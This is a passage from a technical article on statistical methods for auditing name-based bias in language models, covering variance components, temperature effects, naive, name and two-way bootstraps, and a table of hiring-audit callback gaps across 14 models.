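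| 200 | 42 | 10 | 168,000 | 0.032 |

Doubling the number of names reduces the standard error by about a quarter, while collecting ten times as many repeats leaves it almost unchanged. An audit with 200 names per group and a single response per cell would be more than twice as precise as the original and use a tenth as many queries.

Repeats are more useful when the auditor wants a result for a single template. Under the assumed components, the name and name-by-template variances add up to 0.10, while m repeats contribute 0.88/m. The two amounts are about equal at nine repeats, and the contribution from repeats is minor after several dozen. Salinas and colleagues chose 100 repeats to balance statistical power against cost, which is reasonable for their results on individual questions but far more than they needed for an average over all 42.

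The formula also gives the smallest gap an audit can reliably detect. Miller's sample-size formula implies that a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.21 on the common scale under the assumed components. Treating every response as independent would give 0.014, understating the smallest detectable gap by a factor of 15. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that researchers plan sample sizes around the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts.

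More names are available than most audits use. The pool used by Nghiem and colleagues has 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and gender, so a comparison of two races could use 80 names per race. But the extra names may signal race less clearly. Salinas and colleagues picked the 40 names that survey respondents most consistently matched to a race, and the next 40 on such a list would be more ambiguous. Ambiguous names could shrink the gap between races, which would offset part of the gain in precision.

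### Estimating the components

Generalizability theory is a method for planning measurements by splitting variance into components. It comes from educational testing, where researchers wanted to know how much a pupil's score would change with different examiners or tasks. Researchers first run a G-study, in which they collect a pilot sample and estimate the components. They then run a D-study, in which they put these estimates into a formula like the one above to compare possible designs.

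In a G-study with a single template, the auditor calculates the variance of the names' averages within a group and subtracts the part due to repeats, which is the variance within a name divided by the number of repeats. With several templates, the auditor estimates all the variance components at once by fitting a mixed model, a regression that includes random effects.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data in which language models grade students' writing. Repeated runs of one model with the same instructions agreed closely, with a median reliability of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the reliability of a single grade fell to 0.74 when the calculation also accounted for differences between models and between wordings of the instructions. Using five runs instead of one raised it only to 0.78, whereas using four grades from two models and two wordings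 raised it to 0.88.

The method's main weakness is that variance components estimated from only a few units are very uncertain. In the simulation, the estimated variance between the three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.1. A pilot with five names per group would likewise give a very uncertain estimate of σ²(name), the component that matters most.

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analysed 350,000 scores that language models gave to other models' answers. Each judge model favoured some systems more than other judges did, and adding test questions does not reduce this part of the error. With a single judge, reliability on the benchmark MT-Bench could never exceed 0.60, or 0.80 when only the six current judge models were included. Adding questions under one judge is like adding repeats under one set of names, since neither reduces the largest part of the error.

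Measured variance components also differ between outcomes. In the creativity experiment by Haase and colleagues, the choice of prompt accounted for 4% of the variance in the number of ideas and, as mentioned earlier, 36% of the variance in their originality. Repeats of the same prompt accounted for 34% and 11%, respectively. These components are for prompts, not names, but both outcomes were measured on the same responses. An auditor who records both a salary and a hiring decision should therefore estimate the components separately for each.

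The choice of prompts in the pilot also matters. *The Dice Roll Method* examined how many brands models recommend. Five runs per question gave a reliability of 0.96 across 250 different questions but only 0.27 across five versions of one question, with an interval from 0 to 0.52. (These figures are corrected, because the first version of the paper included results from synthetic data by mistake.) Random variation between runs is small compared with the differences between unrelated questions, but it can be large compared with those between near-identical ones. Prompts in a name audit differ only in the name, so a reliability figure from a varied set of questions would overstate the audit's reliability.

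### Why temperature 0 does not help

Setting the sampling temperature to 0 does not solve the problem. It removes most of the variation between repeats, but that variation was the smallest term in the formula for the gap. The repeats become nearly identical, so ρ approaches 1 and the design effect approaches m. For a single template, 100 responses about each of 20 names then carry about as much information as 20 independent responses, and a formula that counts all 2,000 gives a standard error about a tenth of what it should be.

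Temperature 0 can also increase the variation between names. Suppose a model answers every salary question with either $70,000 or $80,000. At temperature 1, it picks the higher figure 45% of the time for one name and 55% for another, so the long-run averages are $74,500 and $75,500, a difference of $1,000. At temperature 0, it always gives the more likely answer, so the first name gets $70,000 and the second gets $80,000, a difference of $10,000.

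Miller's earlier example, in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, shows the general effect of lowering the temperature to 0. At temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12, and the randomness of a single answer adds 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, that randomness disappears, but each question's chance of success becomes either 0 or 1, which raises the variance between questions to 1/4. Lowering the temperature therefore doesn't help a researcher who asks each question once, and it hurts one who asks each question many times, because repeats no longer reduce the total variance. If the chances of success are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, lowering the temperature also raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

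Miller recommends not changing the temperature unless the purpose is to study the model at the new setting. If the provider reveals the probability of each possible next token and the answer is a single token, an auditor can calculate the expected answer directly. That removes the variation between repeats without changing the model's behaviour.

Temperature 0 does not make the output fully repeatable. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites Atil and colleagues, who found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of models configured to be deterministic. Haase and colleagues attribute such differences to the hardware. Graphics processors split a calculation into parts that run at the same time, and servers process requests from different users in batches. Both can change the order in which numbers are added, which can slightly change the result because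 computers round as they add. If two tokens have almost equal scores, that small change can determine which one the model picks, and everything after that token may then be different.

### Shared variation within a run

Sometimes repeats are identical for a reason unrelated to the model. Anand found that 99.8% of the repeated judgments in an early round were exact copies, because the service relaying the requests had stored the first response and returned it again. This made the variation between repeats appear to be zero, and Anand noticed only because the log included an identifier for each response. In a name audit, 100 stored copies would provide no more information than one response. An analysis that treats responses as independent would then badly understate the standard error, while one that treats names as the independent units would still be about right.

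All the responses in a run can also shift together. "Auditing a Moving Target" repeated its 2026 audit after five weeks with the same prompts and settings. GPT-4.1's preference for founders from elite universities barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.38 standard deviations, but the preference of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference was 0.27 in the first half of a single run and 0.42 in the second, although that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

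Such a shift affects all names at once, so neither more repeats nor more names will average it out. Auditors can't estimate its size from one run, and the five-week repeat gave only two runs per model, too few to estimate the variance between runs. They can at least mix the groups throughout the run, so that a change in the overall level of the answers doesn't affect the measured gap. If they instead sent all the Black names in the morning and all the White names in the afternoon, any change in the service between the two would look like a racial gap.

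## The ordinary bootstrap, step by step

The standard error formulas so far all apply to a difference between two averages. An auditor who wants to report a ratio or a median needs a different formula, and many quantities don't have a convenient one. The bootstrap replaces the formula with a simulation that works in much the same way for almost any quantity the auditor can calculate from the data.

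### Efron's idea

An auditor who could run the same audit thousands of times could estimate the standard error directly, by calculating the gap in each audit and taking the standard deviation of the gaps. In practice, the auditor has only one set of data. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed treating those data as if they were the whole population and drawing new samples from them. He presented the method as more basic and more dependable than the related jackknife, which recalculates an estimate several times, leaving out one observation each time.

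Statisticians routinely substitute an estimate for something they don't know, such as a population's standard deviation. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, describes the bootstrap as going further and substituting the observed data for the entire population. The gaps computed from the new samples vary around the observed gap roughly as gaps from real audits would vary around the true gap, so they can be used to estimate that spread. Averaging thousands of them doesn't improve the estimate of the gap itself, because they cluster around the observed gap wherever the true one lies.

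### The algorithm on a toy audit

A toy audit small enough to check by hand has one template, three names per group and four repeats per name. For each name, two repeats score one point above the name's mean and two score one point below it.

| Group | Name | Responses | Name's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1a | 69, 69, 71, 71 | 70 |
| 1 | 1b | 73, 73, 75, 75 | 74 |
| 1 | 1c | 77, 77, 79, 79 | 78 |
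| 2 | 2a | 67, 67, 69, 69 | 68 |
| 2 | 2b | 70, 70, 72, 72 | 71 |
| 2 | 2c | 73, 73, 75, 75 | 74 |

The group means are 74 and 71, so the gap is 3. The naive bootstrap, which resamples single responses as if all were independent, works as follows:

1. Draw 12 responses at random from the 12 in group 1, putting each one back before the next draw. Some responses will appear several times and others not at all.
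2. Do the same in group 2. Efron resamples each group separately in this way when comparing two samples.
3. Subtract the mean of the second resample from the mean of the first.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times. The number of repetitions is usually called B.
5. Take the standard deviation of the B gaps. This is the bootstrap standard error.

One resample of group 1 might include 79 three times and 69 only once, and average 74.8. If the resample of group 2 averages 71.1, the gap in that round is about 3.7. Each group's 12 draws can be made in 12¹² ways (almost nine trillion), so the auditor uses a random selection of them.

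With a large B, the standard error is about 1.25. The gap is therefore 2.4 standard errors from zero, and an auditor using the usual 5% threshold would call it significant.

### Why the result matches the textbook formula

For a plain mean, nobody needs to run the simulation, because a short calculation gives the answer it would converge to. Each draw from a group picks one of its n responses with equal probability, so the variance of a draw is the average squared distance of the responses from their mean. The average of n independent draws has that variance divided by n. In the toy audit, the variances are 11.67 and 7, and the standard error of the gap is

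√(11.67/12 + 7/12) = 1.25.

The textbook formula s/√n differs only in dividing the sum of squared distances by n − 1 instead of n, which gives 1.30 here. The bootstrap value is smaller by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.96 for 12 responses and 0.9997 for 2,000. If Salinas and colleagues had applied the naive bootstrap to their software-developer question, they would have got almost exactly the formula's $171.

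The naive bootstrap therefore assumes independence, just as the formula does, because step 1 draws every response separately. In about 98% of resamples, all three of a group's names still appear, so the simulation mostly resamples answers about the same names. It hardly imitates what would happen if the auditor had picked different names.

If each name had 400 repeats instead of four, with the same means and spread, the naive standard error would fall from 1.25 to 0.12, and the gap would be 24 standard errors from zero. Miller points out more generally that related observations violate an assumption of both the standard formula and the bootstrap.

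Hesterberg's general rule is to resample data the way the researcher originally drew it. An auditor chooses names first and then collects several responses about each. Under this rule, a bootstrap for a claim about names in general has to draw names, keeping all of each name's responses together.

### How many resamples to draw

A bootstrap standard error has two sources of error. The data may not represent the population well, and a finite number of resamples, B, only approximates the result of infinitely many. Raising B reduces only the second error.

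A few hundred resamples are usually enough to estimate a standard error alone. Efron and Gong (1983) tested this in *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation*, using simulated samples of 14 observations for which the true standard error of a correlation was 0.218. The bootstrap estimate was typically off by 0.067 with 128 resamples and by 0.064 with 512. With infinitely many it would have been off by 0.063, so nearly all of the error came from having only 14 observations.

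Hesterberg recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use, and more when a result is borderline, so that two people who analyse the same data don't reach different conclusions because their computers drew different random numbers. If the resampled gaps roughly follow a normal distribution, the random error in a bootstrap standard error with B resamples is about 1/√(2B) of its size, or 5% for 200 resamples and 0.7% for 10,000. Percentiles need more resamples than a standard deviation because they depend on the few results in the tails. Hesterberg calculates that it takes about 15,000 resamples to have a 95% chance that a nominal 2.5% tail really contains between 2.25% and 2.75%.

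Resampling requires no further queries to the model, so the auditor has little reason to limit the number of resamples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used 10,000 throughout *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The example for the evaluation software *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) uses 1,000.

### From resamples to a 95% interval

With the bootstrap standard error, the usual 95% interval for the toy audit runs from 0.6 to 5.4. This kind of interval is always symmetric, even when the estimate is more likely to be far off in one direction than the other. Three common alternatives use the shape of the bootstrap distribution.

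| Interval | How to find the endpoints | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | Sort the resampled gaps and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles | Too narrow in small samples |
| BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) | Take two other percentiles, shifted to correct for bias and skewness | Makes no allowance for uncertainty in the standard error |
| Studentized (bootstrap-t) | Resample the gap divided by its own standard error | Needs a standard error for every resample |

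The percentile interval for the toy audit also runs from 0.6 to 5.4, because the responses in each group are symmetric around their mean.

The BCa method decides which percentiles to use from two numbers. The bias correction, z₀, depends on the share of resampled gaps that lie below the observed gap, and it is zero if that share is one half. The acceleration, a, describes how quickly the standard error changes as the true value changes, and the auditor usually estimates it with the jackknife. Efron and Narasimhan (2021), in *Easy-to-Use Programs for Bootstrap CIs*, give the formula for the percentile to use:

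Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) ).

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a percentile of the normal distribution, and z is −1.96 for the lower endpoint and 1.96 for the upper one. If 54% of the resampled gaps are below the observed one, z₀ is about 0.1. With an acceleration of zero, the interval runs from the 3.9th to the 98.5th percentile of the resampled gaps. If z₀ and the acceleration are both zero, as they practically are in the toy audit, the result is the ordinary percentile interval.

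The studentized interval corrects the standard method by replacing −1.96 and 1.96 with values estimated from the resamples. For each resample, the auditor subtracts the observed gap from the resampled gap and divides the result by that resample's own standard error. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these ratios, q₁ and q₂, are the new values. The interval runs from the observed gap minus q₂ standard errors to the observed gap minus q₁ standard errors. For a difference in means, the usual formula gives each resample's standard error. Other quantities may require a second bootstrap inside the first. With 10,000 resamples and 200 further resamples of each, that takes more than two million calculations.

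*Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (DiCiccio and Efron, 1996) describes the BCa and studentized methods as attempts to improve the standard interval's accuracy by an order of magnitude. In theory, quadrupling the sample cuts the error in how often these intervals miss the true value to about a quarter, but only halves it for the simpler intervals. Hesterberg simulated strongly skewed data to find how many observations each method needs before it misses the true value about as often as it should on each side. The studentized interval needed 101 observations, the percentile interval 2,383 and the ordinary formula 4,815.

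Despite those advantages, the percentile interval is too narrow in small samples, even when the data follow a normal distribution. The bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), and the interval doesn't allow for error in estimating it. By Hesterberg's figures, a 95% interval from ten observations therefore misses the true value 4.8% of the time on each side, instead of 2.5%. He concludes that people have it backwards when they think of the percentile bootstrap as a method for small samples.

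Simulations of language model tests gave similar results. In Arawjo (2026), *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost all settings with up to 100 test items. When the simulations compared two conditions on the same items with yes-or-no scores, no bootstrap method reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. One variant, which adds a little random noise to each resampled value, reached 95% coverage for numerical scores, but its intervals became too wide as the sample grew. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items.

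The sample sizes in these results are numbers of independent observations, so an audit with 20 names per group is a small study when the claim is about names in general.

### The smallest p-value a bootstrap can report

One simple bootstrap test counts the resamples in which the gap vanishes or changes sign. In the toy audit, about 85 of 10,000 resampled gaps are zero or negative. Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, uses a common convention that adds one to both numbers and doubles the result for a two-sided test:

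p = 2 × (85 + 1) / (10,000 + 1) ≈ 0.017.

Adding one prevents the auditor from reporting a p-value of zero when no resample crossed the threshold. It also means the two-sided p-value can't fall below about 0.0002 with 10,000 resamples, or about 0.002 with 1,000. Chandrahas (2026), who describes the evaluation library *evalci*, therefore recommends more resamples when p-values are very small.

The limit can determine the result when an audit runs many tests. The simplest correction for testing 42 templates divides the 5% threshold by 42, which gives 0.0012. With 1,000 resamples, no template could meet that threshold, no matter how large its gap. A p-value at the limit is also a poor measure of the strength of the evidence, since it would be the same for a gap of five standard errors as for one of 50.

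### Whether an auditor needs a bootstrap at all

Miller considers it unnecessary to bootstrap an average score, though this is common in language model testing. The usual standard error formula works for any score with finite variance when there are many questions, so he would use the bootstrap only with a complicated sampling scheme or estimator. Efron and Gong similarly began their introduction to the bootstrap with a problem that doesn't require it, the standard error of an average.

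Hesterberg trusts the formula less, because averages of skewed data approach a normal distribution very slowly. In one of his examples, with 1,664 repair times, the ordinary 95% interval was too low 3.5% of the time instead of 2.5%. The percentile interval corrected only part of this error. But he notes that skewness does much less harm when the two groups being compared are nearly equal in size, as they are in most name audits.

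Bowyer and colleagues object to Miller's formula for a different reason. For tests with 100 questions scored right or wrong, they found that the formula's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a test has only a few questions, a model may get them all right, and the formula then gives an interval of zero width. The percentile bootstrap would too, since every resample would contain only right answers, and it also performed poorly in their simulations. They recommend other methods, such as the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions. Their results cast doubt on Miller's formula in small samples but don't support replacing it with a bootstrap.

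Miller is right that the bootstrap adds little for a simple difference in means in a balanced audit. The case for using it is stronger for other statistics.

For example, Hesterberg compares the rates of heart disease in people with high and low blood pressure, 55 in 3,338 and 21 in 2,676, which gives a ratio of 2.1. The interval of 1.96 bootstrap standard errors around the ratio runs from 0.89 to 3.31 and includes 1, which would mean no difference. If he calculates the same kind of interval for the logarithm of the ratio and converts it back, it runs from about 1.25 to 3.5 and excludes 1. An analyst could therefore choose the scale that gives the preferred answer, and so could an auditor who divides one group's hiring rate by another's. The percentile interval runs from 1.31 to 3.70 on either scale.

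The median has a standard error formula, but it depends on how densely the data cluster around the median, which is hard to estimate. The jackknife gives wrong answers for the median even in large samples, while Efron showed that the bootstrap gives the right one as the sample grows. The bootstrap did reasonably well in his simulations with 13 observations, overestimating the typical error by about 6% on average. The median can still be a problem in salary audits because models often give round numbers. If 95% of the answers are $110,000, almost every resample has a median of $110,000, and the bootstrap standard error is zero.

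Some results take several steps to calculate. An auditor might divide the gap in each template by the standard deviation of its responses, so that salaries and chess predictions are on one scale, and then average over 42 templates. The gaps and standard deviations are all estimates that involve the same names. Deriving a formula that accounts for this is possible but laborious, and any change to the analysis would require a new one. With a bootstrap, the auditor repeats the whole calculation on each resample, including the division by the standard deviation.

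The largest of many gaps is harder to judge, because the auditor picked it for being large. If 42 templates had independent gaps that were all truly zero, the largest would still be more than 2.4 standard errors from zero about half the time. To allow for this, the auditor can recalculate all 42 gaps in each resample, subtract the observed gap from each, and record the largest remaining difference in either direction. These differences show how large the biggest gap could be by chance alone. (The method does not extend to the most extreme single response, such as the highest salary, because no resample can contain a value higher than the highest one observed.)

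The gaps in different templates are not independent, though, because a name that receives high salaries in one template may also receive them in others. The naive bootstrap loses this dependence because it draws the responses in each template separately. Drawing each name together with all its responses preserves it.

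## Resampling names, templates or both

The bootstrap should resample whichever units would change if an auditor repeated the name audit. These might be names, templates or both, depending on the target population.

### The name bootstrap

The name bootstrap draws whole names within each group and keeps all the responses for each name. In the toy audit, with three names per group and four repeats per name, it works as follows:

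1. Draw three names at random from the three in group 1, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Take all four responses for every name drawn. A name that comes up twice contributes its responses twice.
3. Do the same in group 2.
4. Subtract the mean of group 2 from the mean of group 1.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times and take the standard deviation of the gaps.

One resample might contain 1a once and 1c twice in group 1, with a mean of 75.3, and 2a twice and 2b once in group 2, with a mean of 69. The gap in that resample is 6.3.

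As with the naive bootstrap, a short calculation gives the result of infinitely many rounds. The name means have a variance of 10.67 in group 1 and 6 in group 2, and each group has three names, so the standard error is

√(10.67/3 + 6/3) = 2.36.

The gap of 3 is now only 1.3 standard errors from zero, compared with 2.4 under the naive bootstrap. There are only 27 × 27 = 729 possible resamples, few enough to list in full. The gap is zero or negative in 84 of them, or 11.5%, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.23. The naive bootstrap gave 0.017. (Even 2.36 is too small, because a group of three names needs a further correction.)

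Resampling names keeps extra repeats from creating false precision. With 400 repeats per name and the same means and spread, the name bootstrap would still give a standard error of 2.36.

It may seem that the auditor should also resample the repeats within each name, since a new audit would produce new answers. McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, worked out the variance that six resampling schemes give for data in blocks, such as responses grouped by name. Four of them give these results for the toy audit:

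| What the bootstrap draws | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Repeats within each name, keeping all six names | 0.41 |
| Single responses (naive) | 1.25 |
| Whole names | 2.36 |
| Whole names, then repeats within each drawn name | 2.39 |

The first row suits only a claim about these six names. For a claim about names in general, drawing whole names once comes closest to the unbiased answer. A name's mean already contains the random variation between its repeats, so drawing the repeats again counts that variation twice. The difference is small here, but if names did not differ, the extra draw would nearly double the variance. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (Humphrey and Swingley, 2018) therefore recommends keeping all of a drawn subject's observations as they are.

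### The two-way bootstrap

The name bootstrap keeps every template in every resample, so its standard error applies only to the templates in the audit. The two-way bootstrap also draws templates. For the audit by Salinas and colleagues, with 20 names per race and 42 templates, the steps are:

1. Average the 100 repeats in each cell, which leaves 1,680 cell averages.
2. Draw 20 Black names from the 20, with replacement, and 20 White names in the same way.
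3. Draw 42 templates from the 42, with replacement. Use this one draw for both races.
4. Keep the cells where the drawn names and drawn templates meet. If Jamal comes up twice and the chess template three times, their cell counts six times.
5. Calculate the gap, repeat many times, and take the standard deviation.

Step 1 mainly saves computing time. When every cell has the same number of repeats, keeping all 168,000 responses in the resampling would give the same gaps.

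Step 3 is easy to get wrong. GPT-4 suggested about $75,000 in the low-context software-developer template and about $109,000 in the numeric one. If the auditor drew templates separately for each race, the Black names might get the numeric template twice while the White names got the low-context one twice. This would produce a gap of over $30,000 unrelated to race. Using a single draw for both races cancels such differences between templates.

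The two-way bootstrap needs several templates. With one template, every draw returns that template, so the method reduces to the name bootstrap. The output then doesn't show that other wordings could give a different gap.

With the variance components assumed earlier for an audit of this size, the different bootstraps would on average give:

| Units drawn | Standard error of the gap | What the result applies to |
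|---|---|---|
| Repeats within each cell | 0.005 | These names and these templates |
| Templates | 0.025 | These names, and templates like these |
| Names | 0.070 | Names like these, and these templates |
| Names and templates | 0.075 | Names and templates like these |

Recent bias audits often resample only the prompts. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests language models on requests that would shift power, resamples prompts and keeps all of each prompt's rows, across every language, condition and model. Some of its analyses hold the models fixed and, in the paper's words, "describe these models rather than models in general". A name audit that resamples only templates needs a similar caveat that its results describe only the names it tested.

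Resampling templates can be enough if each template has its own signal of group membership. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) treats each combination of an occupation and a source photo as a template and resamples these within occupations. Because the altered faces are made from the source photo, resampling photos also resamples the faces. In a name audit, every template contains the same names, so resampling templates does not resample the names.

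### Why no bootstrap is exact for crossed data

Names and templates are crossed, meaning that any name can appear in any template. McCullagh proved that for such data no ordinary resampling scheme gives a consistent estimate of the variance of the overall average, that is, one that gets arbitrarily close to the true value as the numbers of names and templates grow.

The argument is easiest to follow for a full table with R names and C templates:

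1. The true variance of the average is σ²(name)/R + σ²(template)/C + σ²(cell)/(RC). The last component covers everything specific to one cell.
2. The spread of the name averages reflects differences between names plus some of the variation between cells. The same is true of the template averages.
3. Adding the two spreads therefore counts the cell variation twice, and an unbiased estimate has to subtract it once.
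4. Because of that subtraction, the estimate is negative for some tables. McCullagh shows that every consistent estimate built from squares and products of the data has the same problem.
5. A bootstrap variance is also built from squares and products of the data, but it is the variance of a set of resampled averages and can never be negative. It therefore cannot match a consistent estimate.

The proof covers every scheme in which the draws don't depend on the outcomes. McCullagh thought it unlikely that a scheme whose draws do depend on them would do better, but could not rule it out. Menzel (2017) later proposed a bootstrap for data clustered in two or more dimensions and showed that it is consistent for any fixed data-generating process.

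McCullagh's calculations showed that the two-way bootstrap comes close to the true variance for most values of the variance components. It fails only when names and templates contribute little or no variance, and then it overstates the total by at most a factor of about three. He still concluded that, outside simple independent samples, resampling did not appear to be a reliable way to estimate a variance.

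### Owen's variances for 40 names and 42 templates

Owen (2007), in *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap*, took the more practical view that a slightly wide interval is acceptable. He extended McCullagh's calculations to tables with many empty cells and to names or templates with unequal variances. The method's name comes from an older statistical model in which a researcher samples rows and columns and observes the "pigeonholes" where they meet.

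Owen's formulas depend on a quantity called ν (the Greek letter nu). For names, it is the average number of observations that share a name with a given observation, counting the observation itself. If name i has nᵢ observations and there are N in total,

ν(name) = (n₁² + n₂² + …) / N.

The definition for templates is the same, using the number of observations per template. In a full table of 40 names by 42 templates, with one average per cell, N is 1,680. Each name has 42 cells and each template has 40, so

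ν(name) = 40 × 42² / 1,680 = 42

ν(template) = 42 × 40² / 1,680 = 40.

(A remark in Owen's paper about full tables appears to swap rows and columns, but the definition is clear.)

The variance of the overall average, multiplied by N, is then:

| | General formula | 40 names by 42 templates |
|---|---|---|
| True | ν(name) σ²(name) + ν(template) σ²(template) + σ²(cell) | 42 σ²(name) + 40 σ²(template) + σ²(cell) |
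| Naive bootstrap | about σ²(name) + σ²(template) + σ²(cell) | about σ²(name) + σ²(template) + σ²(cell) |
| Two-way bootstrap | about (ν(name) + 2) σ²(name) + (ν(template) + 2) σ²(template) + 3σ²(cell) | 41.0 σ²(name) + 39.0 σ²(template) + 2.9 σ²(cell) |

The general formula for the two-way bootstrap applies to sparse tables, where most cells are empty. In a full table the extra 2s disappear, and McCullagh's exact results give the coefficients in the last column. The name part is too small by 1/40 and the template part by 1/42, while the cell part is almost three times as large as it should be.

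The naive bootstrap understates the names' contribution to the variance by a factor of about 42, even after the auditor has averaged the repeats. If the auditor instead resamples all 168,000 individual responses, the factor is more than 4,000, because 4,200 responses share each name.

These formulas are for an overall average. For a gap, the template component drops out and the variation in the gap across templates takes its place. Each group has only 20 names, so the name part is too small by 1/20. With the variance components assumed above, the name part is 0.00475 instead of 0.0050, and the cell part is 0.00040 instead of 0.00014. The two errors almost exactly cancel, so the expected two-way standard error matches the true value of 0.075.

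Owen tested the method on 100 million Netflix ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers. ν was about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films. Ratings averaged 3.616 on Sundays and 3.596 on Tuesdays. The two-way standard error of this 0.02 difference, which accounts for variation in both films and customers, was about 0.0026, so the difference was about eight standard errors from zero. Owen needed only ten resamples because a result that far from zero does not require a precise standard error.

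*Consistent and Scalable Composite Likelihood Estimation of Probit Models* (2023) used data on customers and items to check the two-way bootstrap against a formula that allows for the same kinds of dependence. The two sets of standard errors agreed closely. Ignoring the dependence made the variances too small by factors of 3 to 954, depending on the coefficient.

### When the two-way interval is too wide

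The two-way bootstrap counts the cell variation three times: in the spread of the name averages, in the spread of the template averages, and again when the resampling picks individual cells. This overcount is harmless when names account for most of the variance, as in the example above.

The two-way bootstrap's overestimate of the standard error matters more when the model hardly distinguishes between names. Suppose the name and gap-by-template components were both zero in Nyarko's audit, with the others unchanged. The true standard error would be 0.012, and the two-way bootstrap would give 0.020, about 1.7 times as large. An auditor could then miss a small gap, but would be unlikely to report a false one.

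Owen mentions a possible correction, which is to run both bootstraps and subtract twice the naive variance from the two-way variance. The result can be negative, and it doesn't provide resampled gaps for computing percentiles. For a plain difference in means with a full table, the auditor can instead estimate the variance components directly and put them into the formula for the gap.

Humphrey and Swingley find two-way resampling too conservative, so they resample only one factor. They choose the one with more levels because this gives better coverage. They also cite Bakshy and Eckles, who show that allowing for one kind of dependence gives valid tests under the typical null hypothesis.

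That advice would understate the standard error in a name audit. Nyarko's audit has 42 templates and 40 names, so an auditor following the rule would resample templates and get a standard error of 0.025 instead of 0.075. Humphrey and Swingley's motivating example compares two conditions within each participant, so differences between participants largely cancel. Differences between names don't cancel, because each name belongs to only one group. An auditor who resamples only one factor should therefore resample names. Resampling templates alone would be safe only if no name affected the answers, but names can differ from each other even when the two groups have the same average.

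### Random weights for very large audits

Drawing names and templates is quick with 1,680 cell averages. It becomes awkward when an audit has millions of responses stored on many machines, because every machine needs to know which units each resample contains. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping Data Arrays of Arbitrary Order*, replace the draws with random weights:

1. Give each name a weight of 0 or 2, with equal probability.
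2. Give each template a weight of 0 or 2 in the same way.
3. Multiply the two to get the weight of each response, which is 0 or 4.
4. Calculate each group's weighted average, dividing by the group's total weight, and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat with new weights and take the standard deviation of the gaps.

Other weights with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 also work, but Owen and Eckles found that this "double or nothing" version gives the most stable variance estimates. If the name is used as the seed for the random number generator, every machine that handles a response about Jamal computes the same weight without communicating with the others, and the software needs to read each response only once.

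The resulting intervals closely match those of the two-way bootstrap and also tend to be too wide. The weights are less suitable for very small audits because, with five names per group, all of a group's weights are zero in one round out of 32, and the gap for that round is undefined.

The method also extends to more than two factors. Owen and Eckles analysed 18 million Facebook comments with three: the person commenting, the person who shared the link, and the link itself. American users wrote longer comments than British users on the website, but shorter ones on mobile phones. Both differences stayed significant when they reweighted all three factors, but the intervals were much wider than in an analysis that ignored links, because a few links had huge numbers of comments.

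Each added factor makes the overcount worse. The bootstrap counts variation specific to a single combination three times with two factors and seven times with three. Adding a factor that contributes little variation therefore still inflates the standard error.

### An audit of 14 models that resampled job postings

The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues shows how a careful cluster bootstrap can still leave out the variation between names. They started with 6,007 entry-level job postings in the United States, chosen to resemble those of Fortune 500 companies, and used 6,006 in the race analysis. For each posting they created four pairs of otherwise identical applicants, one with a distinctively Black first and last name and the other with a distinctively White first and last name, for a total of 24,024 pairs. Fourteen models answered yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone screen.

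The gap is the callback rate for White names minus the rate for Black names. Only pairs in which the two applicants got different answers affect it.

| Model | Gap (percentage points) | 95% interval | Only White name called back | Only Black name called back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 | 953 | 443 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 | 871 | 904 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 | −0.40 to +0.07 | 428 | 467 |
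| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 | 1,382 | 1,421 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | −0.73 to +0.02 | 1,099 | 1,183 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 | 926 | 1,016 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.07 | 786 | 881 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 | 381 | 527 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.47 | 193 | 354 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.94 to −0.44 | 404 | 571 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 | 985 | 1,234 |
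| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 | 543 | 792 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 | 511 | 895 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 | 1,460 | 2,183 |

Nine of the 13 models released after GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured Black names, and the intervals for the other four include zero. A gender comparison of 13 of the models showed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and ten of the other 12 models significantly favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

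To get the intervals, Gao and colleagues resampled the 6,006 postings 2,000 times, keeping all four pairs of each posting together. Their reason was that pairs from the same posting are not independent. In practice this made almost no difference. If all pairs were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

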